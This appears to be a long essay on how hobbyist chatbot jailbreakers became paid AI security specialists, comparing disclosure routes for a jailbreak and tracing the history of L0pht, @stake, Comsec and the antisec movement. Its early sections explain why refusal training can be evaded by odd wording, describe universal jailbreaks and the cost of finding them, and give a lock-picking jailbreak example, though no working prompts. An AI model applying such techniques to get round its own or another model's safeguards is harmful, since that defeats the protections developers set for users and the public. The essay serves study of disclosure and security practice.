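# From hobbyist jailbreakers to paid AI security specialists

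## Jailbreaks, red teaming and ways of reporting a flaw

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. People began jailbreaking chatbots in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly for amusement, and posted the results on Reddit, Discord and X. Some of them now win prizes for jailbreaking, hold contracts with AI companies or are employed by them.

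Computer hackers went through a similar change from the 1990s on. Underground groups, whose members used pseudonyms and worked outside companies and universities, became security consultancies, and other hackers accused them of selling out. The best-known of these groups is L0pht, in Boston. The accusation was partly practical, because someone who finds a flaw in a product can warn its users, but a company that pays the finder may prefer to keep the flaw secret. To judge whether paying finders reduces what the public learns, one has to know roughly how a jailbreak works and what its finder can do with it.

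### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing. At that stage it will continue almost anything a user types. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which the assistant answers some requests and refuses others, and adjusts it towards the replies that human raters or other models prefer. The resulting model tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse in training, but it has no built-in list of forbidden topics, so it may answer a request whose odd wording makes the resemblance too weak.

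Developers know this and add further layers of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, lists monitoring that catches a harmful answer before the user sees it, and systems that detect and ban malicious users. According to BGR, Anthropic built one such filter by having its model Claude write many sample prompts and replies. Its researchers translated the prompts into other languages, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filter to tell harmful from harmless. Because this rewriting relies on known jailbreaks, a published jailbreak can also help defenders.

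*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak. ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, saying it was illegal, but explained it when given a prompt from a public website of jailbreaks. The term comes from phones, where jailbreaking means removing the maker's software restrictions, for instance so that iPhone owners can add apps of their own choosing.

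People can jailbreak a chatbot by writing to it, without the specialised technical knowledge needed to jailbreak a phone. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of the most active people in the field in December 2022 and January 2023. They included professors and security testers, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers call chatbot jailbreaking the first form of computer hacking to require no particular knowledge of computing. They also cite a study of 92 users in which people without special training broke chatbots' restrictions, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. The interviewees had no settled name for what they did. Some talked of spells and alchemy, and one compared it to "hacking at something with a machete".

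Jailbreaking has since become harder, at least on some models. Jailbreakers now aim for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one answer. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had tested, but the effort varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get answers about biological misuse from one model. Getting them from another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique.

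In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58. The toolkit found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated the cost at more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums. On some models, though, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the low-effort attacker behind those figures, which helps explain why companies want to hire such people.

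### Red teaming and permission

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with its owner's permission. The phrase comes from military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team from the same side defends. Inie and colleagues extend the term to the hobbyists they interviewed, because these people meant no harm and shared what they found. That seems a fair description of their motives, though the researchers admit that interviewees were unlikely to confess a crime to them. But this wider use of the term leaves out the owner's permission, which matters a good deal.

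Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, describes one kind of attack on AI as deliberately getting round restrictions set by the system's owner. Under this definition, the owner decides what counts as an attack. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly forbids users to bypass the guardrails of its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking as an example. The company may warn offenders, or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI was more permissive in 2023, when a spokesperson told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but it also reserved the right to ban those who kept breaking its rules.

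A hobbyist can break a chatbot's terms of service by typing the same words that a hired tester has permission to type. That permission protects the tester, but it also lets the company set conditions. A common one is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal what they learn.

### One flaw, five routes

Suppose that on 1 March a translator named Ruth finds a universal jailbreak in a chatbot made by Calder, a fictional company. Calder is the vendor, meaning the company that makes the software, device or model with the flaw.

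Ruth can post the prompt on X that evening. Calder, its customers and anyone with bad intentions learn of it at the same time, and nobody pays her, though the post may build her reputation. This is full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail, with or without the vendor's consent. *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that mediates between finders and vendors, gives the arguments for it: customers can see how serious the problem is and demand a fix, and other researchers can check the claim. But anyone can use the jailbreak until Calder blocks it. Some people publish without weighing these arguments. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and they give this confusion as one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

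If Ruth prefers coordinated disclosure, she writes to Calder on 1 March and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, whether or not she is paid. Many people call this responsible disclosure, but CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes the two. In responsible disclosure the finder sets the timetable, while in coordinated disclosure the two sides negotiate it, sometimes through a third party. Software companies and researchers have largely settled on a delay of about 90 days. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that generally allows 60 days for security flaws in public systems, including universal jailbreaks. On that timetable, Calder would know about the flaw in March and the public would know by 30 April.

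The 60 days make sense only if Calder can fix the flaw, which is often uncertain with AI. Transluce reserves its fixed timetable for flaws with a specific and feasible remedy. It decides case by case about others, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter or manipulate, because a long private wait protects no one if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. It may also tell other developers whose models could share a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers themselves publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors. If Ruth's jailbreak also works on a rival's chatbot, the rival will probably hear of it only if she reports it to them.

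Ruth's third option is a bug bounty, a standing offer by a vendor to pay outsiders who report flaws. Calder learns of the flaw on 1 March, when Ruth files her report. It confirms the report and pays her $5,000 in April, then changes its filters in May. When the public learns of the flaw, if ever, depends on the programme's rules. Katie Moussouris helped Microsoft and the Pentagon set up their bounties. The Record's *The nature of bug bounty programs is changing* describes the original idea as hackers reporting flaws and companies paying them and quietly patching the software.

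Sources disagree about how much bounty programmes restrict finders from publishing flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allow public disclosure, including Anthropic's and Google's channels and OpenAI's bounty programme. Only three let the finder stay anonymous. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, compares the rules of five bounty platforms, including the two that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and argues that most of them let a vendor delay publication indefinitely while the finder must keep quiet. Both may be right, since a programme can allow publication in principle but let the vendor decide when it happens.

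Older evidence from software supports the blog's point. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, quotes an investigation by the magazine *CSO* which concluded that the platforms had come to sell researchers' silence to companies that wanted it. The platforms' NDAs forbade researchers even to mention that a private bounty existed. Moussouris, still an advocate of bounties, complains in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* that companies fix the faults the public can see and put off the rest, or use NDAs to keep them hidden. Publication can put pressure on a company to act, as in a case ProPrivacy recounts. The video-call company Zoom offered the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh a bounty on condition that he sign a strict NDA. He refused and published, and after a public outcry Zoom removed the component that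 had made the attack possible, which it had not previously agreed to do.

Something similar may have happened with a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the account of a researcher who privately reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them "resolved". Months later he tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He says the company did not answer his reports. This is only his account, and outsiders would not know about it if he had not gone public.

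Bounties are also under strain from AI-generated reports. Google stopped taking reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty after a flood of invalid AI-generated submissions, Markovic (2026) reported in October in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a similar flood, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

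Ruth could instead sell the jailbreak to a third party. In the software trade, the buyer is usually a broker, who might pay her on 10 March and pass the flaw to clients such as government agencies within days. The broker and clients don't tell Calder, because a fix would make the flaw useless to the clients, and they don't tell the public either. Some buyers do inform the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative, for example, reports the software flaws it buys and allows the vendor 120 days before publishing them. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't show what Ruth might be paid, since they measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns against reading them as market prices.

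Finally, Ruth can tell nobody. She isn't paid, and the flaw stays open until somebody else finds it or Calder happens to close it. CERT/CC notes that some finders stay silent in the hope that criminals will never discover the flaw. This is one form of non-disclosure, which covers any flaw that its finder never publishes, whether by choice, by sale or under contract. Contracts matter most for professional testers. If Calder had hired Ruth under an NDA in February, it would have learned of the jailbreak on 1 March and paid her for it, and the public might never have heard about it. Even Transluce, which has a firm policy of publishing, concedes that an NDA signed in exchange for privileged access may override that policy.

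### Three charges in one

"Selling out" can mean that a person took money, lost the freedom to criticise whoever pays them, or stopped publishing. These can happen separately, though people who make the accusation tend to assume they go together. Ruth could accept Calder's $5,000 and still publish in May, with the programme's approval, and say that Calder had been slow. If she stays silent because she fears what criminals would do with the prompt, she has stopped publishing for a reason unrelated to money. And a hobbyist who has never been paid may still soften her criticism of a company that can close her account.

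Each of the eight cases below, three from before chatbots and five from AI, covers who paid, whether the person who found the flaw could still criticise the payer, and what that person still published.

Publication is the hardest of these to judge because it comes in degrees. CERT/CC describes a limited form, in which the finder announces a flaw and its effects but withholds the details that would let others exploit it. FAR.AI did roughly this when it published the cost of breaking each model with only excerpts of the jailbreaks. Readers can see which chatbots are weak but can't break one by copying a prompt. It is therefore no great loss in itself if fewer complete jailbreaks appear on public forums, provided that people can still find out that a flaw existed, how serious it was and whether the vendor fixed it.

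Even if paid finders publish less, the public may not know less as a result. Money may attract people who would never have spent seven hours on a single model for fun, and some of what they find may become public under a bounty's rules or in a tester's report. Published flaws can be counted, but CERT/CC observes that data on non-disclosure are hard to come by because undisclosed flaws are by definition hidden. A count of published jailbreaks therefore can't show how payment has affected what the public knows. Any judgment has to rely more on the terms that finders accepted and on what they said and published before and after they were paid.

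## L0pht and @stake: a hacker group becomes a consultancy

Other underground hackers had tried to make a living from their skills before L0pht did. In June 1991, three former members of the Legion of Doom, a hacker group founded in 1984, opened a security consultancy in Houston called Comsec Data Security. It had closed by the end of 1993. The reasons it failed help explain why L0pht did so much better at the end of the decade.

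### Comsec and the customers who would not trust it

Three of the founders, Chris Goggans, Scott Chasin and Kenyon Shulman, had hacked under the names Erik Bloodaxe, Doc Holiday and Malefactor. The fourth, Robert Cupps, was a former securities trader. They sold audits, training and penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report how.

The Legion had given its knowledge away, most visibly in four technical journals about operating systems and networks. Goggans told Gilboa, in *Interview with Erik Bloodaxe* (1994), that the founders dissolved what was left of the group because they now wanted to "spread the knowledge around the corporate world for money". He thought this was a logical progression, since nobody should still be breaking into systems at 35. Comsec's plan to sell this knowledge more or less fits one part of the charge of selling out, that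 hackers stop publishing once they are paid.

The founders of Comsec Data Security were open about their past, and the firm's *Comsec Security Press Release* (1991) describes it as made up mainly of the defunct Legion. In reports from the trade paper Computerworld, which Dispater (1991) reprinted in *Phrack World News*, a security specialist at General Motors said the company would never hire such people. An administrator at an insurance group said he might reconsider if they stayed straight for five to ten years. The authorities had arrested about twelve former members of the Legion, though none of Comsec's founders faced charges. Comsec offered to break into General Motors for free if the company promised not to prosecute, and said it already had contracts with three large firms.

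In July 1991, at least six rival consultants admitted that Comsec had tricked them. Someone claiming to be Karl Stevens, a vice president at the software company Landmark Graphics, had asked them for detailed proposals for a security audit, with prices. They sent the proposals to a Houston address that turned out to be the home of two of Comsec's founders. Comsec's lawyer conceded that using Landmark's name was an error. Goggans told Spitz, in *Phrack Profile of Chris Goggans* (1991), that the firm had done nothing unusual. The rivals agreed that consultants often pose as customers, but they objected to Comsec posing as a real company. According to Abernathy, in *Ex-Hackers' Tactics Attracting Criticism*, Comsec blamed the complaints on competitors who wanted to discredit it.

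Goggans later blamed those competitors for the firm's collapse. He told Gilboa that large accounting firms threatened to withdraw their advertising from trade magazines that dealt with Comsec, so the magazines would not print his articles. Conference organisers cancelled his talks. An oil company approved a large, multi-year contract, then refused to sign because it did not do business with criminals. Goggans sold the shares meant to pay for his college education, put the money into Comsec and lost it. This is his own version, and the Landmark affair must have helped his rivals make their case. But the boycott he describes is plausible, given what General Motors was willing to say to a newspaper.

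Readers of the technology site Slashdot still remembered Comsec in January 2000, when they discussed L0pht's merger under *l0pht Joins with Others to Form @Stake* (ContinuousPark, 2000). One recalled that the industry had driven Goggans out while "every old school hacker" called him a sellout. Another suggested that Comsec failed because few companies worried about computer security before they were on the Internet.

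Goggans later returned to publishing by taking over *Phrack*, an underground electronic magazine, but made no money from it. Amateurs could read it for free, while companies and government agencies were supposed to register and pay. Only one did, and Goggans named several of the others in print as cheats. He was sharing knowledge for free again, and could insult the industry that had shut him out more freely than before.

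### Bugtraq and the value of a published flaw

Chasin's next project, Bugtraq, did more for hackers' careers than Comsec had. He founded it on 5 November 1993 as a public mailing list about security flaws. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* contrasts it with the advisories that CERT/CC then issued, which could be vague and omit information from the original report. Anyone could post the full details of a flaw on Bugtraq, and nobody screened the messages for the first year and a half. The first archived post, by the hacker Peter Shipley, took a recent CERT advisory as its subject line. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked Shipley for supplying exactly what he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise".

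Supporters of full disclosure argued that the underground already knew many of these attacks, so publishing them let administrators check their own systems. They also thought vendors would fix little unless somebody embarrassed them. *A disaster foretold*, a feature on L0pht's warnings, gives this some support by describing software companies whose profits depended on new features and hardly at all on keeping hackers out. Some opponents called the pressure on vendors a form of extortion. Chasin himself began moderating the list in June 1995 because of the noise. Moderation later served to keep out stolen credit card numbers and attack code with hidden malicious functions.

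Bugtraq also gave hackers a public record of their work. People with NASA and university addresses discussed flaws there with people from domains such as crimelab.com. Hackers could show potential employers what they had found, and some dropped their pseudonyms to get the credit. One told Goerzen and Coleman he knew early on that he wanted to work in the industry and have his achievements attached to his own name.

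This is central to *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 Data & Society report by Goerzen and Coleman that gives the fullest scholarly account of how hackers became professionals. Drawing on archives and dozens of interviews, the report argues that hackers won legitimacy in two ways during the 1990s. They negotiated a form of full disclosure that respectable technologists could join in, and they remade their public image through stunts, work with journalists and the labels black, white and grey hat, which describe how far a hacker is willing to work outside the law. On this account, publishing flaws was how hackers became employable. That complicates the idea that employment simply ends publication, but it also suggests why a hacker might publish less after being hired.

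The account fits the difference between Comsec and L0pht quite well. Comsec's founders asked customers to trust them because of a frightening name, while anyone could read L0pht's work by the time it looked for investors.

### The loft

L0pht began as a storage room. Around 1992, Count Zero and Brian Oblivion, two hackers who lived in the same building in Boston's South End, had filled their apartments with second-hand computers, and their wives ran a hat-making business in the remaining space. They rented a loft round the corner for the computers and the hat business. *‘We Got to Be Cool About This’* (Fisher, 2018), the first part of an oral history of the group, describes how the hat business failed and other hackers moved into its half of the loft to share the rent. They included Space Rogue, Weld Pond and Kingpin, who was still at school. Mudge, whose real name is Peiter Zatko, joined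 later and became the group's leader.

At first, L0pht's members published little. After the monthly hacker meetings in Boston, a smaller group went on to a bar, where anyone who brought an exploit (a working means of attack) earned a free round of drinks. Weld Pond describes this as a time of no disclosure, when people shared exploits among themselves. L0pht's members adopted full disclosure, which critics would later accuse paid hackers of abandoning, only a few years before the merger.

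L0pht's advisories on flaws in widely used software, posted to Bugtraq and other lists, made the group known outside hacker circles. In one, Christien Rioux, an MIT student known as Dildog, described a serious flaw he had found in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 4 and included the exploit. Weld Pond recalls in *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out’* (Fisher, 2018) that Microsoft then proposed that L0pht report flaws to the company first and publish after it had fixed them. The group thought this reasonable.

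Weld Pond believes that this was the first coordinated disclosure, which is hard to check. Another member, Silicosis, remembers that L0pht always worked with the vendor and waited for a patch, but that cannot be true of the Explorer flaw. Microsoft offered L0pht a fix but no money, and L0pht began to delay publication before it had investors, so the delay should not be attributed to @stake's money.

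The group's best-known product also came out of its quarrel with Microsoft. Mudge wrote the first version of L0phtCrack in about 24 hours, while ill with flu, because he needed to test the strength of Windows passwords at his job with the technology company BBN. Weld Pond added a graphical interface. Anyone, including network administrators, could use the program to find weak passwords. The group gave away the source code for non-commercial use and charged about $20 for the Windows version, regardless of the customer's size. Mudge thinks the US Air Force bought a single licence for the whole service. Even so, the program became one of L0pht's main sources of income. Dildog worked on it as an employee before he became a member.

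The group remained impolite after coming into contact with Microsoft. In July 1997, Microsoft staff took Mudge and two other critics to dinner in Las Vegas, between two hacker conferences. One guest called the dinner a good first effort, but Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. A couple of weeks later, Goerzen and Coleman report, L0pht sent several mailing lists a long message headed "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht", which mixed insults with technical details of a new version of L0phtCrack.

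On 19 May 1998, members of L0pht testified to a US Senate committee under their pseudonyms. They said that any one of them could disable the Internet in the United States within 30 minutes. LinuxSecurity's *Infamous Internet hackers become security consultants* later repeated this boast in its summary of the merger. In a magazine article quoted in *L0pht in Transition*, Schneier gives L0pht's tools much of the credit for making vendors take flaws seriously. He says companies had previously pretended that the flaws weren't real.

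### Rent, salaries and a Winnebago

Most members had day jobs, at BBN, a computer shop or a hospital laboratory. Space Rogue says they first wanted L0pht to cover its rent and electricity. Once it did, they wondered why it couldn't pay their salaries too, so they could "just hang out all day and play".

The group lost a founder over this ambition before any investor appeared. Mudge and others wanted a new space, real projects and a focus on security. Count Zero preferred a loose collective with no defined purpose, and he had his own career in neuroscience research. When L0pht moved to Watertown, outside Boston, he stayed behind. His account in Fisher's history is not bitter, but it shows that members were arguing over commerce well before outsiders accused the group of anything.

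L0pht sold software and consulted for US government departments, including Justice, Defense and Energy, according to Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends*. It still could not pay everyone, so the members looked for investors and came close to a deal with Cambridge Technology Partners, a local consulting company. The last part of the oral history on the security news site Decipher describes how the deal fell through.

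Mudge suspected that the buyers did not understand what they were buying, so he proposed a full penetration test of their company. L0pht would receive about $5,000 for the test if the deal fell through. The company signed the legal agreements. Kingpin tried a very obvious password on the executives' voicemail and got into the messages of the vice president leading the negotiations. L0pht learned from them how much the buyers were willing to pay, and turned down lower offers. It also learned that the buyers had doubts about the two hardware specialists, Kingpin and Brian Oblivion, and that the vice president was dismayed by a request for a Winnebago full of surveillance equipment, like the one in the film *Sneakers*. When the hackers presented their findings, the executives worked out within five minutes what had happened, and they never spoke to L0pht again.

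Weld Pond concludes that nobody should let the other side test their network during a negotiation. The story also shows that L0pht's methods fitted awkwardly with ordinary business. Comsec had deceived its competitors to learn their prices. L0pht had permission to break in, but used what it heard to bargain with the people who had given permission.

### The merger of January 2000

The group then turned to @stake, a security consultancy that already had founders and funding. L0pht's members knew some of the people there, including Dave Goldsmith and Window Snyder, which made them less wary. Through intermediaries, they also made a sort of pact with Dan Geer, a respected security expert they had never met: he would join if they did.

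The companies announced the merger on 6 January 2000. DeLong (2000) forwarded the press release to a mailing list in *Keep an eye on these guys*, assuring readers that L0pht would never have merged for money alone. According to the release, the venture capital firm Battery Ventures provided more than $10 million in initial funding for @stake. This was an investment in the whole company, not the price of L0pht, so it doesn't show how much any hacker received. Of the five senior people named in the release, only Mudge, the new vice president for research and development, came from L0pht. Another, Phil Tams, had been a senior manager at Cambridge Technology Partners.

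The investors wanted to sell security to large companies that were moving their business online. The press release cites a forecast that demand for network security services would pass $1.6 billion in 2002. Comsec had had no such market, so L0pht's success seems to owe something to this demand as well as to its reputation.

Mudge told USA Today, in an article reprinted in Hack Story's *L0pht*, that the group lacked the management skills to deal with all the customers who approached it. In the press release, he said that @stake's "vendor neutrality" would let L0pht stay true to its roots. The company would sell advice and no software of its own, so it would have no product to protect. It could still take fees from the companies whose products L0pht had attacked, and Microsoft soon became a client. One Slashdot reader saw some irony in the word "neutrality", since L0pht had not been neutral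 about Microsoft before.

Mudge told Computerworld that L0pht itself would become something like a charity, with a scholarship fund. According to *Odd jobs* (2009), which includes a report on the group's move to @stake, he was already writing a paper for a council that coordinated research on information defence among agencies such as the NSA and the CIA.

### Who gained

The sale turned out well for some members and badly for others. *Hacker Mudge Returns to BBN* (Fisher, 2005) reports that Mudge became an executive but left after a few years and stayed away from the security industry for a while. Kingpin got a funded hardware laboratory that L0pht could never have afforded, but the company couldn't make money from his work.

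Space Rogue lost his job early on. By his account, the investors brought in a chief executive who did not understand hackers, and who fired him to show who was in charge. The others did not fight the decision. Kingpin has apologised to him many times since, and says, "We went in as a group, and left as individuals." L0pht's members had decided things among themselves, down to who paid the bills, but after the merger a manager they had not chosen could fire one of them.

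People outside the original group also gained. The bug bounty advocate Moussouris had known the members since she was a teenager and joined @stake around 2002 to work with her friends. Snyder moved from @stake to Microsoft, where she started BlueHat, a conference that invited hackers in. By then Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, a change that Goerzen and Coleman credit partly to years of public attacks by L0pht and others. A L0pht member summed up Microsoft's new policy to them as "If you can't beat them, hire them".

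### What @stake still published

On the day of the announcement, a Slashdot reader who welcomed the merger asked whether L0pht would "still be releasing holes". The group continued to publish vulnerabilities for at least the first year. On 12 December 2000, @stake announced several flaws in AOL's instant messaging program, listing Dildog first among three authors. AOL already had a fixed version available.

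The form of the announcement caused a dispute, however. @stake sent Bugtraq (2000) a notification that listed the affected versions and the severity but linked to its own website for the complete advisory. A message to the list reproduced the notification and asked readers for a yes-or-no vote. Weld Pond defended the practice the next day in *@stake Advisory Notification Format* (2000). He said that @stake remained committed to full disclosure and free advisories, and that its advisories now contained more information. He pointed out that many vendors published nothing even after they had fixed a reported flaw, so without independent researchers nobody would keep a check on them.

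His argument is a good one, and the public could still read the findings for free. But the new format brought readers to a company's website, where they would also see its services. Publishing findings had become advertising, as it had been to some degree since L0pht started selling L0phtCrack. A few months of advisories and a statement of principle also don't show how much @stake found for clients and kept private.

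In 2002, @stake also joined Microsoft and several other companies in the Organization for Internet Safety, which drew up guidelines for reporting flaws and giving vendors time to fix them. L0pht had roughly followed this practice since Microsoft's email about Internet Explorer, but @stake was now helping vendors set a standard that people might use to judge hackers who had never agreed to it.

### The offer to Phiber Optik

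@stake was willing to hire only some hackers from the underground. According to *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik* (Poulsen, 2000), the company tried to recruit Mark Abene, known as Phiber Optik, for its new New York office in August 2000, but withdrew the offer in the last stages of hiring because of his hacking past. That past was seven years old by then, and @stake had apparently not known about it when it approached him.

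Eight months earlier, the same company had advertised its merger with a "renowned hacker think-tank." L0pht's members presented themselves as researchers, and Mudge swore to Computerworld that he had never broken into a corporate network, so @stake's position was less inconsistent than it looks. But @stake was selling the glamour of the underground to clients who would have been alarmed by much of it. Abene would have just about met the standard of the administrator who told Comsec in 1991 that he might reconsider after five to ten years.

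### Dan Geer and the client

Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, lost his job in September 2003 after he criticised Microsoft, which had been an @stake client for several years. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that because most computers ran Windows, a single attack or virus could spread to a great many of them, and that organisations should buy software from several vendors. An industry association published the paper on 24 September.

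That morning Geer told reporters on a conference call that he worked for @stake and that the opinions were his own. On Thursday @stake announced that he was "no longer associated" with the company. *Fired or Resigned?* (Mark, 2003) quotes the company's statement that it had not approved the report and that the report's "values and opinions" were not in line with its own. The company gave Geer's last day as Tuesday, the day before the report came out. In *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003), Geer said that these statements could not all be true.

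@stake's explanations are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its officials told Fisher that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft being a customer. But an anonymous official told Computerworld, in a story excerpted on the mailing list Full Disclosure (2003), that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client and that the issue was "ethics and respect for clients". The official also said the report's content didn't matter, but the company's public statement objected to the report's opinions.

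@stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft was involved in Geer's dismissal, and there is no evidence that Microsoft asked for it. Geer accepted that nobody would ever know, and added that a sufficiently powerful company doesn't need to ask. But if the unnamed official described the reason correctly, @stake was prepared to punish criticism of a client even without a complaint from the client.

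Geer said the dismissal surprised him because he had voiced similar opinions in speeches and papers throughout his time at @stake, and thought his job was to be ahead of the industry. @stake seems to have tolerated his criticism of Microsoft until it drew enough attention. Employees can't easily predict a limit like that, so cautious ones probably say less than their employer would allow.

The pressure also reached people who did not work for Microsoft's suppliers. Geer had asked nine academics to sign the paper, and all of them declined. He said they found it too risky for people in their position, since tenure protected their speech but not their funding. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who had read drafts and decided for other reasons not to sign, called Geer's dismissal intimidation. Schneier, a co-author, kept his job at Counterpane, the security company he had founded. *Strong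 reactions to CCIA security report give it added credibility* reports him saying that his colleagues understood he did not speak for them when he wrote about security. A firm with paying clients could evidently tolerate such writing, though Schneier's position as founder probably helped.

Some hackers took the affair as the end of L0pht. Frank Darden, who described himself as an old fan, wrote to the Firewall Wizards mailing list that a chapter of history had closed, and that he had enjoyed watching "Dan and co." grow from supposed menaces into a legitimate business. Adam (2003) replied by pointing to Geer's career at companies such as DEC and Open Market. Geer had never been in L0pht. His paper was about the structure of a market and disclosed no new flaw, so his dismissal is evidence about the freedom to criticise a client, but weak evidence about whether @stake was still publishing advisories.

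### Selling out, according to the people who did it

The accusation took several forms. On Slashdot in January 2000, an anonymous reader mocked hacker websites that had merely renamed themselves security sites. On a mailing list for hacktivists, people who hack for political ends, one writer worried less about the money than about "defection to the other side". He wrote that hacktivists should be very alarmed if @stake turned out to be another firm that hunted hackers, but that it might also bring some sense to corporate policy. Others were delighted, and thought that if anyone deserved to make money from what they loved, it was L0pht. A more hostile group soon attacked the security industry itself.

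The members' replies concede some of the criticism. Mudge compared L0pht to a garage band that could stay the greatest on its block or sign with a record label. He and Weld Pond had discussed the choice at length and accepted that they would water down their message a little to reach a much larger audience. Weld Pond says that members wanted a full-time job but also wanted to go on exactly as before, and that this may have been wishful thinking, since hardly anyone then paid people to do research. Moussouris understands why people grieved for the "purity" of their craft, but points out that commercial hacking has opened careers to many others.

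Mudge's defence is stronger than it sounds, if one applies it to the right period. When L0pht was independent, it criticised Microsoft as rudely as it liked, but software companies were slow to respond. People who had learned in that world then helped change how Microsoft dealt with hackers by working inside the industry. But L0pht had decided for itself what to say, and after 2000 its members worked for a company that could drop a colleague or disown an opinion when business required it. Mudge had expected the message to become weaker, but Geer's case suggests that @stake preferred to say nothing on some subjects.

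*Strong reactions to CCIA security report give it added credibility* noted that by September 2003, @stake's website gave no sign that anyone from L0pht still worked there. This shows that the company no longer needed the L0pht name to attract customers, though it is poor evidence of who still worked there. Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus software, bought @stake in 2004. In 2006, Weld Pond and Dildog, now using their real names, Chris Wysopal and Christien Rioux, founded Veracode, which companies pay to check software for flaws.

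## Hackers who stopped publishing: the anti-security movement and "No More Free Bugs"

Some hackers thought that people like L0pht had published far too many security flaws. They called themselves the anti-security movement, or antisec, and from 2001 they urged other hackers to keep flaws to themselves. In 2009 three well-known researchers told their colleagues to stop handing over flaws for free.

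### "Save the bugs"

The movement borrowed part of its case from Marcus Ranum, a security researcher who worked in the industry. In November 1999 he complained that security firms were hiring former "bad guys" and charging customers $400 an hour for their work. He advised anyone who read about a shocking new flaw to ask whether the person announcing it also sold the remedy. *Visions of (In)Security* (Goerzen, 2024) traces how the underground took up this argument. Some accounts date the movement to 1999, but the Icelandic hacking group security.is did not open the website anti.security.is until early 2001.

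The site, Anti Security, carried an anonymous policy with six rules. Hackers should not disclose flaws to the world or release exploits on public forums. Those serious about security should notify only the vendor. A hacker whose exploit leaked should also tell the vendor, and once a flaw was public, he could post his exploit somewhere out of the way. Nobody should pass on a flaw someone else had found.

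The policy defends these rules with the example of an imaginary hacker who finds an obscure flaw in a common server program. If he keeps it within a trusted group, it may go unfixed for years and do almost no damage. If he wants fame instead, he gives the vendor about five days and then posts the flaw and the exploit on Bugtraq. Few readers then install the patch, and thousands of "script kiddies", people who run attack programs they could not have written, break into hundreds of thousands of machines.

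The numbers are invented, but the worry was reasonable. *Vulnerability disclosure debate*, a timeline, lists a September 2001 article by the journalist Kim Zetter on how the success of the Code Red worm had revived the debate. The policy's weaker point is its assumption that no criminal will find the same flaw and that everyone in the trusted group will keep it secret, even though the policy also states that exploits leak far too often.

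Other contributors to the site cared more about who profited. One argued that security firms needed published exploits because script kiddies used them in attacks that raised sales, while skilled hackers lost their access as vendors fixed the flaws. Another thought a secure Internet would amount to a police state, with no means of resistance. A third complained that hackers who defended full disclosure were enriching corporations "without receiving their fair share of the millions of dollars".

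Antisec therefore accused hackers of selling out by publishing, because a post on Bugtraq could double as a job application. L0pht's critics had also worried about hackers selling out, but they feared that those who took money would stop publishing. The Phrack High Council, a group allied with antisec, defined a white hat as anyone who helped the security industry, including by posting flaws, so even an unpaid student who warned the public about a flaw counted as one.

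Some supporters were more accepting of paid security work. Members of ADM, an underground group that the site listed as a supporter, had founded the security firm Qualys in 1999. The company could sell scans for known flaws without revealing new ones. Stephen Watt, who wrote some of the movement's early texts under the name jim_jones, also worked there.

Digit, a member of security.is, later told Phrack (2003) that he and his friends had wanted to keep their exploits private so that they could enjoy them for a while. The movement's talk of making the world more secure, he said, was not the real reason for it. He thought full disclosure was just as selfish, since people published for fame and money. He blamed antisec's failure on constant arguments among its supporters. Digit can't speak for all of them, but his account fits the policy, in which the best outcome is a flaw that a few hackers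 can exploit for years.

### Defenders of publishing, and a new mailing list

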